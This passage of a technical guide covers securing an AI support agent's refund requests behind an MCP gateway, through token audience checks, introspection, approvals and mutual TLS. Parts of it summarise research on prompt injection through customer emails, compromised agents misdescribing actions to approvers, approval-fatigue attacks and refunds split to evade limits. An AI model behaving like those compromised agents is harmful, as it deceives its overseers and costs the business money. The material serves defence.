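The fix is to decode a real token, compare its `aud` with the value in the API's settings, and change one to match the other. MCP recommends the form without the trailing slash. If old and new tokens will overlap, the API can accept both exact strings and drop the old one later.

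A slash is only one possible difference. Zuplo, which sells a gateway that avoids the problem by issuing its own tokens, has collected what four common login systems put in the claim:

| Login system | Audience in an access token |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra ID, version 2.0 tokens | The API's client ID, a long string of letters and digits |
| Auth0 | An identifier chosen when somebody registered the API; MCP's `resource` parameter has no effect until an administrator turns on a setting |
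| Keycloak | The client IDs of services, and sometimes nothing |
| Amazon Cognito | Nothing, unless the client asked for a token for one particular address |

With Cognito, a program that isn't acting for a user can't request such a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* lets a server confirm in some other way that a token is meant for it. Giving the service its own issuer would do this.

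If a developer leaves out the `audience` setting in FastMCP, a popular kit for building MCP servers, the server accepts every access token its issuer has signed and shows no error message. Zuplo rightly considers this worse than a failed audience match, because users report a failed match within minutes.

Even a correct setting works only if the library enforces it. In Apache CXF, a Java toolkit, the class for checking access tokens didn't validate the audience, so a token for one service also worked at another (*CVE-2026-50627*). The project fixed this in versions 3.6.12, 4.1.7 and 4.2.2.

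A check can also fail because separate services expect the same audience. The MCP Registry is a directory of servers, and anyone can run a copy of its software. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-44428*, every copy before version 1.7.6 expected the audience `mcp-registry`, so someone with a token for one copy could publish to another. The shop would make the same mistake if its test copy of the refunds API also used the name `refunds-api`. If both copies trusted the same authorisation server, someone could then use a test token to pay out real money.

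### Verify locally or ask the authorisation server

The API runs the nine checks itself, without calling another system once it has the keys. The one serious drawback is that the API keeps accepting a token the company has revoked until it expires, because revoking a token doesn't change its signature or expiry time.

Introspection closes this gap. Richer (2015), in *RFC 7662*, defines it as a request in which the service sends the token to the authorisation server and asks about its current state:

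```
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.shop.example
Authorization: Basic cmVmdW5kcy1hcGk6...
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=eyJhbGciOi...
```

The API has to identify itself, or an attacker could use this address to test guessed tokens. For a valid token, the response contains `"active": true` and usually some of the token's claims. For a revoked, expired or unknown token, the response is just `{"active": false}`, without a reason. That response still has a success status code because the request itself was valid, so code that checks only the status code would accept every revoked token.

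The authorisation server checks the signature, the expiry time and any revocation. If the token is restricted to certain services, Richer also requires the server to check whether the service that sent the query is one of them. But the `aud` and `scope` fields are optional in the response, so the refunds team should find out whether its server includes them and compare them as in steps 7 and 9. Zuplo points out that FastMCP's ready-made introspection component has a setting for scopes but none for the audience.

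Suppose Ana's agent malfunctions and sends 200 requests a minute. The company revokes its refunds token ten minutes before the token expires. If the API verifies tokens locally, it can accept another 200 × 10 = 2,000 requests. If it uses introspection and stores each answer for 30 seconds, it can rely on an old answer for at most 30 seconds after the revocation, so it accepts at most 200 × 0.5 = 100 more requests.

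| Method | Longest delay after revocation | Further requests at 200 a minute | Calls to the authorisation server over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, ten-minute token | 10 minutes | 2,000 | 1 exchange by the gateway |
| Local, two-minute tokens | 2 minutes | 400 | 5 exchanges by the gateway |
| Introspection, answers stored for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 100 | 1 exchange and about 20 introspections |
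| Introspection on every request | Almost none | Only those already in progress | 1 exchange and 2,000 introspections |

The figures are counts of requests that pass the token check. The shop's daily refund limit would stop most of these requests from costing money, but a service without such limits would carry out all 2,000.

*FirecREST v2* (2025) explains why FirecREST, a production system that lets programs use supercomputers over the web, verifies short-lived tokens locally. Its developers accepted that they couldn't revoke a token and that changes to a user's role would take effect late, because each token expires very soon after it is issued.

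Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, also recommends short lifetimes and validating the token on every call instead of storing an earlier decision. Taken strictly, that would rule out the 30-second cache. Richer leaves the choice to the designer, but says the API must never store an answer past the token's expiry time and notes that highly sensitive services can do without a cache.

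Introspection may still report an exchanged token as active after the company has revoked the agent's original token. The refunds team should test this by revoking a test agent's access and then introspecting its exchanged token.

Some newer designs don't yet specify how to revoke tokens. In March 2026, Doyensec found that the draft extension for companies, which uses three tokens in succession, described no way to invalidate them, and warned that each vendor might invent its own. Teleport, which sells access-control software, sponsored the research, but readers can confirm the gap in the draft.

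For refunds, the shop should combine the two methods. The API first runs the nine checks, which discard forged and misdirected tokens without calling the authorisation server, and then introspects the token just before it pays. For looking up a refund's status, local verification is enough. In an emergency, the team can act faster for this one service by setting the agent's limit to zero in the API's own records.

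### What each method costs in time

The published timings come from small tests, mostly by people describing their own products. Krutrim, which offers an identity system for agents, timed both methods on a laptop. Ory's *Performance and benchmarks* gives introspection timings for Ory's own OAuth server. Faithlife's *Faster API calls with JWT access tokens* (2018) is older but describes a live system whose services checked every token with a central server. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (2026) is a case study of MCP tools inside a company, and *xChk* (2026) includes a test over the public internet.

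| Source | Local check with stored keys | Fetching the keys | Asking the authorisation server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim | 0.055 ms on average | | 20 ms, median |
| Ory | | | 13.3 ms, median; 79.9 ms for the slowest 1% or more |
| Faithlife | | | 10–35 ms within one data centre |
| *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* | About 5 ms | 25–35 ms | |
| *xChk* | | 161 ms, median | |

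The two local figures differ by a factor of about ninety, probably because Krutrim timed little beyond the verification. Neither delay would matter for a refund. In the company case study, a complete tool call took 90 to 120 ms, and the check accounted for about a twentieth of that time. The remote figures are closer together, and it is reasonable to expect a remote check to take 10 to 35 ms when the authorisation server is nearby.

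Load is also a small problem at this scale. Introspecting all 200 requests a minute means three or four checks a second, and Ory's server handled about 5,100 a second in its benchmark. Faithlife had more trouble because a single page could depend on several services, each of which had to look up the user. Four checks in a row at 20 ms each would add 80 ms of delay.

Storing the answers only partly helped Faithlife. It ran several copies of each service and spread requests among them, so a request could reach a copy that had not yet stored an answer. If the shop runs four copies of the refunds API, it should expect up to 80 introspections instead of the 20 calculated earlier. The limit of 100 requests stays the same, since no copy keeps an answer for more than 30 seconds.

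### New keys

An authorisation server replaces its signing key from time to time, and the API has to notice. The usual method relies on overlap:

1. The server publishes the new key, `shop-8`, next to `shop-7`.
2. After every service has had time to fetch it, the server starts signing with `shop-8`.
3. When the last token signed with `shop-7` has expired, the server removes `shop-7` from the list.

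With ten-minute tokens and 30 seconds of leeway, the third step can come about eleven minutes after the second. If a token has a key ID the API doesn't recognise, the API should fetch the list again and refuse the token if the key is still missing. It should also limit these fetches, perhaps to one a minute. Otherwise anyone could send tokens with invented key IDs and make the API flood the authorisation server with requests.

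If somebody steals the key `shop-7` and the company immediately removes it from the list, an API that stores keys for 24 hours may still accept the thief's tokens for another day. The tokens' ten-minute lifetime doesn't prevent this, because the thief sets the expiry time. Storing keys for at most an hour shortens this period, and the team should also be able to clear stored keys by hand.

Using separate keys for identity tokens wouldn't limit the damage. Bertocci explains that a service can't tell which published key is meant for access tokens, so it has to accept any of them.

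### Clocks that disagree

If the API's clock runs 40 seconds fast, the API rejects the refund token 40 seconds early by the authorisation server's clock. If the clock runs slow, the API accepts the token after it has expired. Step 8 allows some leeway for this, which Bertocci suggests should usually be no more than a few minutes.

A few minutes of leeway for clock differences is generous for a token that lasts ten minutes. At 200 requests a minute, 30 seconds of leeway allows up to 100 requests with an expired token, while three minutes allows up to 600. Servers that set their clocks from a common time source rarely need more than 30 seconds. If the token has a start time, the same leeway should apply to it, because a service whose clock is slow can otherwise reject a token that is already valid.

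### When the authorisation server is unreachable

During an outage, a service can keep verifying tokens itself if it already has the key. *Securing 5G OpenRAN with a Scalable Authorization Framework for xApps* (2022), which deals with programs that control mobile networks, describes how a service fetches a key once and can then verify every token with the same key ID on its own. The refunds API could do this too, but only within the hour for which it keeps keys. With introspection, a service can check only the tokens for which it has already stored an answer.

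| Situation during the outage | What the API should do |
|---|---|
| It has the token's key, and the key is less than an hour old | Verify locally and continue, where local verification is enough |
| It doesn't recognise the key ID and can't fetch the list | Refuse |
| It has just restarted and has no keys | Refuse |
| The action requires introspection, and a stored answer is less than 30 seconds old | Continue, if the team allows stored answers for that action |
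| The action requires introspection, and there is no such answer | Refuse |

In the rows that end in refusal, the API can't determine whether the token is valid, so it has to fail closed. An emergency setting that let the API use old answers for longer would keep refunds going during an outage, but an attacker could then cause an outage to keep using a revoked token.

When the API refuses a request for this reason, 503 ("Service Unavailable") is a more accurate status code than 401, which would make the gateway try to fetch a new token from the server that is down. Accepting stored keys gains at most ten minutes, because the gateway can't exchange tokens during the outage either and its last refunds token expires within that time.

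### How many MCP servers check tokens properly

Nobody appears to have measured this directly. Several studies from 2026 come close, and their figures are easy to mistake for an answer.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one let any caller query more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database without a token. The company had meant the database for internal use.

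They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one. The test covered nine kinds of flaw in how a client registers and obtains a token, such as whether an attacker can redirect a login code to their own address. It did not cover whether a server checks the audience of a token it receives, so the results do not show that the servers fail to validate tokens.

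*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, well above the roughly 70% implied by Zhou and colleagues' figures. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including sites where people share hobby projects, and over 40% of the servers in one round had disappeared three days later. The two samples probably contain different mixtures of experiments and lasting services. A server without OAuth may still have some protection, such as requiring a fixed key.

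*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned 14,353 servers for token passthrough and, after correcting for false alarms, estimated a rate of about 0.54%, or some 78 servers. This suggests that passthrough is rare, but the figure doesn't count servers that accept tokens meant for other servers without forwarding them.

Developers report trouble more often. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 55 people who build MCP servers, 42% of whom had encountered faults in token validation. This category includes servers forwarding tokens without checking them, which is dangerous, but also audience mismatches that only block legitimate requests. The survey therefore shows that validation is hard to get right, but not how many servers are insecure.

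An outside survey also can't easily show whether the gateway or the service behind it checks the token. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, puts one OAuth gateway in front of all of them. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of Smithery's servers admitted strangers, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere, though that 35% was only seven servers. A refusal by Smithery's gateway looks the same from outside as a refusal by the server behind it, so the servers themselves might check every token or none.

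Older MCP servers may not check a token's audience. MCP began in November 2024 with no authorisation rules and has required tokens to be issued for a named server only since June 2025, according to the timeline in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). Dhamsania concludes that companies with more than a handful of servers should enforce the rules at a gateway. The surveys support a narrower conclusion, that a company shouldn't assume a server it didn't build checks the audience.

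A company can test in minutes whether its own services check which service a token was issued for, by sending each one a genuine token that the same authorisation server issued for a different service. An outside researcher usually can't get such a token, which may be why no survey has tried this.

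## Decide whether this action on this record is allowed

A token that passes all nine checks permits refunds in general, so the refunds API still has to decide whether to allow this refund on this order.

Many APIs skip that decision, a mistake OWASP calls broken object-level authorisation. *AuthProbe* (2026) explains that an API with this flaw receives an object's identifier, such as an order number, and acts on the object without checking that the caller is entitled to it. An attacker needs only an ordinary login and somebody else's order number. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaw ranks first on OWASP's list of API risks.

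### Split the decision between gateway and service

Kumar and colleagues have the gateway control access to tools and the upstream system control access to data. In the shop, the gateway decides whether `support-agent` may call `create_refund` for Ana, and the API decides whether the agent may refund €140 on order 8812. To make both decisions, the gateway would need copies of the records and rules of every service behind it, and those copies would always be slightly out of date.

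When an agent acts for a person, the gateway gives the agent that person's role and no further permissions. The upstream system then decides whether to allow the action as if the person had made the request.

For Ana's agent, that isn't strict enough, because the API would apply only her €500 limit. It has to apply the agent's €200 limit as well.

### Combine Ana's rights with the agent's

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) allow an agent to access a resource only if a person who may use the resource has delegated to the agent and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. Their approach builds on OpenFGA, an open-source policy engine that stores permissions as relationships and follows them to check access.

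In one example, Bob is allowed to view a folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in the engineering department's area, which includes the folder, so it is allowed to view the folder too. When the hour ends or somebody removes the session, the agent loses access at its next request, even if it still holds a valid token.

For a refund, the order has to be in Ana's region, and the amount has to be within the smaller of the two limits:

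min(€500, €200) = €200

The API should calculate the agent's effective limit from the two stored limits on each request. If the company cuts Ana's limit to €150, her agent's effective limit falls to €150 at once. A combined limit stored on the day she delegated would still be €200.

### Decide four requests

Suppose Ana's region is North. Order 8812 is in North, and the customer paid €140 for it. Order 9127 is in South, and that customer paid €90. The API could decide like this:

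```
decide_refund(claims, order_id, amount, request_id):
  begin database transaction
  user  = staff record for claims.sub
  agent = agent record for claims.act.sub
  order = order record for order_id, locked until commit
  if a record is missing or amount <= 0       refuse
  if request_id was used for this refund      return that result
  if order.region is not user.region          refuse
  if amount > min(user.limit, agent.limit)    refuse
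  if amount > order.paid - order.refunded     refuse
  add amount to order.refunded
  save request_id with the user, agent, order and amount
  commit, then send the payment
```

The table compares what the gateway and the API can decide about four requests from Ana's agent, in this order.

| Request | Gateway | Refunds API | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €140 on order 8812 | Allows it | The order is in North, the amount is under €200, and €140 is left to refund | Pay |
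| €320 on order 8812 | Refuses it, because the amount is over €200 | The amount is over €200, and over the €140 the customer paid | Refuse |
| €90 on order 9127 | Allows it | The order is in South | Refuse |
| Another €140 on order 8812 | Allows it | Nothing is left to refund | Refuse |

The gateway can stop the €320 refund because the amount is in the request. But it can't tell the last two requests from one that should be allowed, because only the order's record shows the region and the earlier refund.

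The second €140 refund may be an honest mistake. If the first request timed out, the agent may try again because it can't tell whether the customer got the money. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the service can recognise a repeat. They warn that this isn't enough for agents, because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. For example, it could split the refund into two payments of €70 with new identifiers. Checking each refund against the amount left on the order stops those payments too.

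Without the lock on the order, two copies of the API handling simultaneous requests could both read that €140 is left, and both pay. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the service to check a limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. If the payment company doesn't respond, the API should keep the €140 reserved until it confirms whether the refund was paid, because releasing it early could let a second refund through.

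### Take each fact from a source the caller can't change

The API should take Ana's name only from the verified token. If the request body also has a field such as `"employee": "ana"`, the API must not use it to decide permissions. The model fills in the arguments of a tool call, so an instruction hidden in a customer's email could make it put any employee's name there.

The same care applies to facts about the order. Yang and colleagues describe a flaw in a popular business-intelligence platform, where users can delete their own access tokens. The code used a well-known policy library to check whether the caller could delete the token, and stopped if the answer was no. But it built the description of the token from the caller's own name and organisation instead of reading the stored token, so the library always checked a token that appeared to belong to the caller. Any user who knew the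 identifier of somebody else's token could delete it.

In the refunds API, the mistake could look like this:

```
# Wrong: compares Ana's region with itself
allowed = may_refund(user, region = user.region)

# Right: reads the region from the stored order
allowed = may_refund(user, region = order.region)
```

Both versions approve every legitimate refund, so ordinary tests pass with either one. The request can specify the order and the amount, but the service must get the caller's identity from the token and everything else from the company's records.

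Yang and colleagues set four conditions for such a check. It must act for the authenticated caller, cover the object that the code then uses, stop the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. For example, permission to read an order isn't enough to refund it.

A tool that traces where each value in a check comes from found 112 exploitable access-control flaws in open-source applications. A language model asked to find authorisation flaws in the code for deleting access tokens reported none. On 69 pairs of flawed and repaired code, the model alone caught 46.7% of the flawed versions, and the tool caught 85.2%. A team that uses AI to review its code should ask whether there is a check and where each value in it comes from.

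A correct decision can also become wrong if a service reuses it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorisation. A cached decision does little harm on a server that only one person can reach, so the figure doesn't measure how many servers strangers can exploit.

### Bind a state handle to its owner

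Some operations take several calls. For example, an API might return the handle `rf-5521` when an agent prepares a refund, and the agent then sends the handle back to confirm the payment. MCP no longer has its own sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls uses handles like this, which the agent passes as ordinary arguments. A handle can therefore end up in a chat log, a summary or a message to another agent.

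Under the Model Context Protocol, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. They should use random handles that expire, and store the data under both the handle and the user's ID, which must come from the verified token. Similarly, the refunds API would store Ana's prepared refund under `ana:rf-5521`. If Ben's agent sent `rf-5521`, the API would look for `ben:rf-5521`, find nothing and refuse the request.

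The shop should add the agent's name to the key, because Ana might have another agent with a lower limit. The API should also repeat the whole decision when the agent confirms, since somebody may have refunded the order in the meantime.

### Tie an approval to the exact refund

Suppose a customer returns a €320 chair from order 8950, which is in Ana's region. Ana is allowed to refund it because her limit is €500, but her agent is not, because its limit is €200. The company could let the agent prepare the refund for Ana to approve. Her approval would lift the agent's limit for this refund only, and her own limit would still apply.

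European payment rules offer a model. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code must cover the total and the named payees.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. If the agent's software can write to the chat, a compromised agent can produce a "yes" there itself. Approving a whole session doesn't meet the second condition, because it isn't limited to one exact action. The action could still be changed after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where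 this could be measured.

For the chair, the API could store this record:

```
{
  "approval": "ap-7f3c",
  "order": "8950",
  "order_version": 4,
  "amount": "320.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "pay_to": "original card",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "approver": "ana",
  "expires": 1796466000,
  "used": false
}
```

1. The agent requests the refund. The API stores the record but doesn't pay.
2. Ana opens an approval page with her own login, which the agent can't use. The page takes the order, amount and destination from the record, not from the agent's description.
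3. Ana approves, and the API repeats its checks with her €500 limit in place of the agent's €200.
4. The API marks the approval as used and then pays the refund in the record.

The second step matters because an agent can describe its action misleadingly. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user asked an agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent also sent a hidden copy to an attacker. All fifteen language models acting as approvers allowed the action when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they read a summary built from the actual call. Across the wider tests, such summaries raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the figures don't show how often Ana would notice such an attack.

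The record includes the order's version number because circumstances can change after an approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves payment of invoice 4711 and then blocks the vendor, so the old approval no longer authorises the payment. The paper's design also uses up the approval before the payment starts, so a crash can't lead to a second payment. *Agenra* (2026) likewise treats a permit as used even if the tool fails. In the shop, if a crash interrupted the process after Ana's approval was used up, she would have to approve again, after the API had checked with the payment company whether the customer already had the money.

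The token can also carry an approval in the IETF-standard `authorization_details` field. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would let a service refuse a request with the code `insufficient_authorization_details` and describe the permission it needs. This would help when a refund is too large for the agent to make without approval, but not with the second refund on order 8812, which nobody should approve.

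Approvals have two weaknesses that the API can reduce. An agent can send so many requests that a tired person eventually accepts one. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this worked 45% to 60% of the time, even against their own design. The API should therefore limit how many requests can wait for Ana at once. An agent can also avoid asking for approval, for example by splitting the €320 refund into payments of €200 and €120, so the API should apply the agent's limit to its total refunds on the order, not to each payment.

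### Choose where the rules run

The refunds team can write these rules as ordinary code, as in the example above. With many rules, a policy engine inside the service is easier to maintain, because the team can read and change the rules in one place. The engine needs a description of what each call would do. *AC4A* (2026) uses a function that takes a call with its arguments and returns permissions sufficient for that call. For example, a call to read one file requires read permission for that file. For `create_refund`, the function would have to look up the order to find its region. For calls that nobody has described yet, *AC4A* suggests requiring very broad permissions, which blocks them for most agents.

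An embedded engine protects only the functions that call it. If a developer adds a function for bulk refunds and forgets to call the engine, the new function is unprotected. The engine also can't correct false information, as the access token flaw showed.

Rules in the database can cover functions that a developer forgot. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a row security policy is a condition that the database applies to every query on a table. This one limits each employee to orders in their own region:

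```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE orders FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_region ON orders
  USING (region = (SELECT region FROM staff
                   WHERE login = current_setting('app.user')));

-- at the start of each transaction, from the verified token:
SELECT set_config('app.user', 'ana', true);
```

If Ana's agent requests order 9127, the query returns nothing, even if the API's code doesn't check the region. The value `true` in the last line limits the setting to one transaction, so Ana's name can't carry over to the next request on the same connection.

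PostgreSQL doesn't apply the policy to superusers, accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute or, normally, the table's owner. The `FORCE` line removes the owner's exemption but not the others, so the API should connect with an ordinary account. An attacker who can run their own SQL through the API's connection can set `app.user` to another name. The database also can't stop a program from calling the payment company directly.

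If an old system can't check tokens or take new rules, the company can put a small proxy in front of it. The proxy verifies the token, looks up the order and decides whether to allow the request. If the request is allowed, the proxy forwards it with the old system's fixed key. *SUDP* (2026) describes a similar component, called a custodian, which holds the secret and uses it only for an operation the user has authorised, while the old system keeps its existing interface.

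Anyone with an old copy of the key could still bypass the proxy, so the company should replace the key and let the old system accept connections only from the proxy. The proxy should also build a new request from the values it checked instead of forwarding the original, because if the original contained two amounts, the proxy might check one while the old system paid the other. Another program could still refund the order between the proxy's lookup and the payment, unless every refund goes through the proxy.

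### Limit harmful combinations across services

Suppose a customer's email contains instructions for Ana's agent to look up 200 addresses and send them to a stranger. The orders service allows the lookups because the agent may read orders in Ana's region. The mail service allows the message because the agent routinely sends email. Each check is correct for that service's own records, but the addresses still leave the company. The company can lose money in the same way if the refunds API pays €140 for the lamp and a separate voucher service issues a €140 voucher for it.

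The gateway is in a better position to notice, because it handles the calls to all of these services. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gateway that keeps a history of each session and allows a call only if it meets six conditions:

1. The caller has a verified identity.
2. The action is within the caller's rights and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
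4. An action with a large impact has a single-use approval for its exact parameters.
5. The gateway can write the action to its log.
6. The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

A forbidden combination can be a pair, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. Once the agent has done one, the gateway refuses the other for the rest of the session. Longer sequences cover indirect routes, such as copying the data to a file before sending it.

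Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can reach a forbidden outcome if the list includes, for each forbidden outcome, at least one pair of actions required to reach it. The gateway refuses the second action of a pair because the first is already in the history. The proof assumes that the list is complete and that the gateway decides on one action at a time.

Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to imitate a fully compromised model. It covered 609 task-attack combinations.

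| Type of attack | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four domains |
| Deleting data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing data, such as calendar entries or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zero result is good evidence that the gateway enforces its list whatever the model does, but weaker evidence that the list would stop an attacker who looks for gaps in it. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair from it let 39.9% of them succeed.

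The restrictions also block useful work. In a separate AgentDojo test, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could grant approvals, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. With no approvals, the drop was 18.8 points for banking tasks and 4.0 for travel tasks. The restrictions could block much of a support agent's work, because it reads orders and emails customers every day. The shop would need a narrower rule, such as allowing emails only to the customer whose order the agent has read.

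Muruaga assumes that attackers can't compromise the gateway, its policy engine or its keys. The history covers only one session, so the design misses an agent that reads data in one session and sends it in another. Muruaga says the design doesn't replace the services' own authorisation checks. It leaves the parameters of individual calls to other controls, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks still succeeded. A refund on the wrong order is an attack of this kind, and the refunds API has to stop it.

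The later *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) also checks where parameters come from. The company marks some sources as trusted, and the gateway refuses a sensitive value that appears only in untrusted ones. If three other orders appeared only in a customer's email, Ana's agent couldn't refund them, while order 8812 would pass because it also appears in the support ticket's own record. This could stop refunds that the API would have to approve because every fact in its records is correct. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, though each result comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker can't bypass the gateway's tool interface, so the code-running tool in Ana's agent would need its outbound network access locked down.

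## Set up mutual TLS between the gateway and the service

The checks on Ana's limits and on order 8812 don't identify the machine that sent the request. If somebody copies a refund token from the gateway's memory and sends it from the test machine before it expires, the token passes all nine checks. Mutual TLS (mTLS) prevents this because the gateway, as the client, and the refunds API, as the server, must prove their identities to each other with certificates before the API acts on any request.

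### How the handshake works

Each side has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a certificate, which it can show to anyone. A certificate contains a name, the public key that matches the private key, a start date, an expiry date and the signature of the certificate authority that issued it. The gateway's certificate links its public key to the name `agent-gateway.shop.example`.

TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses, begins each new connection with an exchange of messages called a handshake. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current rules. With certificates on both sides, the steps are:

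1. The gateway sends a random value and a temporary public key for this connection.
2. The API replies with its own random value and temporary public key. Both sides can now calculate the same secret keys, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. The API asks for a client certificate. In ordinary TLS, it leaves this message out.
4. The API sends its certificate, and signs all the messages so far with its private key.
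5. The gateway checks who issued the certificate, its dates and its name. It then verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate.
6. The gateway sends its own certificate and its own signature over the messages so far.
7. The API makes the same checks on the gateway.

Each side also sends a code calculated from the shared keys and the whole exchange, which exposes any tampering along the way.

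The owner of a certificate proves its identity with a signature that only the holder of the private key can make. The certificate isn't enough on its own, because anyone who has seen it can keep a copy. The signature covers new random values from both sides, so one recorded from an earlier connection can't be reused.

A server can request a client certificate without requiring one. If the client sends no certificate, or one that the server doesn't accept, Rescorla's TLS 1.3 specification lets the server either end the connection or continue and treat the client as unauthenticated. The refunds team has to configure its service to end the connection in both cases.

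The handshake confirms to the API that the program at the other end holds the gateway's private key, and it protects the data from being read or changed on the way, but it carries no information about Ana, her agent or the refund.

The gateway's certificate shows that a connection came from the gateway only if nobody else has the private key. Microsoft's *Secure API Management backend connections* tells administrators to upload a file that contains the key, or to store it in Microsoft's Key Vault. Anyone who can read that file or vault entry can pose as the gateway, although the same document says an attacker can't present the right certificate because the private key never leaves the gateway.

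### What mutual TLS and tokens each miss

| Attack | If the API checks only the gateway's certificate | If the API checks only the token |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sends a stolen refund token from the test machine | The API refuses the connection | The API accepts the token until it expires |
| A stranger exploits a bug in code that runs before the token check | The stranger doesn't get as far as that code | The attack can succeed |
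| A gateway error lets Ben's agent request a refund | The API pays | The API refuses, because Ben has no token for refunds |
| The gateway sends a token meant for the parcel service | The API pays | The API refuses, because the audience is wrong |

*What Is Mutual TLS (mTLS)?*, a guide from the open-source gateway project Apache APISIX, also recommends using certificates and tokens together, because a certificate identifies the connecting service and a token identifies the user.

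### Create the certificates

The company first needs a private certificate authority, which is a key that signs certificates for its own systems. The authority then issues a certificate to the gateway under a name that no other program uses. These commands, for the common tool OpenSSL, are enough for a trial:

```
# The private authority
openssl req -x509 -newkey rsa:2048 -nodes -days 365 \
  -subj "/CN=Shop internal CA" -keyout ca.key -out ca.crt

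# The gateway's key and certificate
openssl req -newkey rsa:2048 -nodes \
  -subj "/CN=agent-gateway.shop.example" \
  -keyout gateway.key -out gateway.csr
openssl x509 -req -days 30 -in gateway.csr \
  -CA ca.crt -CAkey ca.key -CAcreateserial -out gateway.crt
```

*Backend Mutual TLS*, a guide for the open-source Envoy Gateway, uses similar commands and warns that an authority created this way is only for testing and demonstrations. Anyone who copies `ca.key` can issue a certificate in any name. For live systems, the company should use a managed service or an authority it already runs and protects. Apache APISIX advises against using the same authority for internal services and outside partners.

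Amazon's gateway has supported this arrangement only since 8 September 2026. Before that, it could present only a certificate that it had generated and signed itself, according to AWS's *Amazon API Gateway now supports mutual TLS for backend integrations* (2026). Services that required a certificate from a company authority rejected it.

### Make the service accept only the gateway

The refunds API can leave the handshake to NGINX, a widely used web server, running on the same machine:

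```
map $ssl_client_s_dn $known_caller {
    default                          0;
    "CN=agent-gateway.shop.example"  1;
}

server {
    listen 443 ssl;
    server_name            refunds.shop.example;
    ssl_certificate        /certs/refunds.crt;
    ssl_certificate_key    /certs/refunds.key;
    ssl_client_certificate /certs/ca.crt;
    ssl_verify_client      on;

    if ($known_caller = 0) { return 403; }
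    location / { proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:8080; }
}
```

The line `ssl_verify_client on` requires callers to present a certificate from the shop's certificate authority. The `map` block then checks the name in that certificate against a list of permitted callers. The nightly job for cancelled orders would get its own certificate and a line in the `map` block, and the API would still limit it to cancelled orders. The API must accept connections only from its own machine, at 127.0.0.1, or callers could bypass NGINX.

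Envoy Gateway's example gives the service only a certificate authority to check against, so the service doesn't check the name on the client certificate. In AWS's *Bring your own client certificate for backend mTLS in Amazon API Gateway*, NGINX verifies the certificate, and a small program behind it checks the dates again and looks for the name on a list.

A service can also identify a certificate by its thumbprint, a hash of the whole certificate. Microsoft recommends checking thumbprints when a company manages the exact set of trusted certificates, and checking the issuer and name when an authority issues certificates to known callers. Checking the thumbprint is stricter, but the thumbprint changes with every renewal, so checking the name suits a certificate that lasts 30 days better.

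If the API recognizes the gateway by the name in its certificate, replacing the certificate doesn't lock out a thief who has copied the gateway's private key. The replacement has the same name as the old certificate, so the API accepts both until the old one expires. To prevent this, the API can check the certificate authority's list of revoked certificates, or the company can issue the replacement under a new name and remove the old name from the API's list of accepted names.

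### Make the gateway verify the service

The gateway sends a token with every refund, so it must know that it has reached the real refunds API. Otherwise a program that takes over the API's network address could collect the tokens. In Envoy Gateway, which runs on the container system Kubernetes, one resource can hold both halves of the arrangement:

```
apiVersion: gateway.envoyproxy.io/v1alpha1
kind: Backend
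metadata:
  name: refunds-api
spec:
  endpoints:
  - fqdn:
      hostname: refunds.shop.example
      port: 443
  tls:
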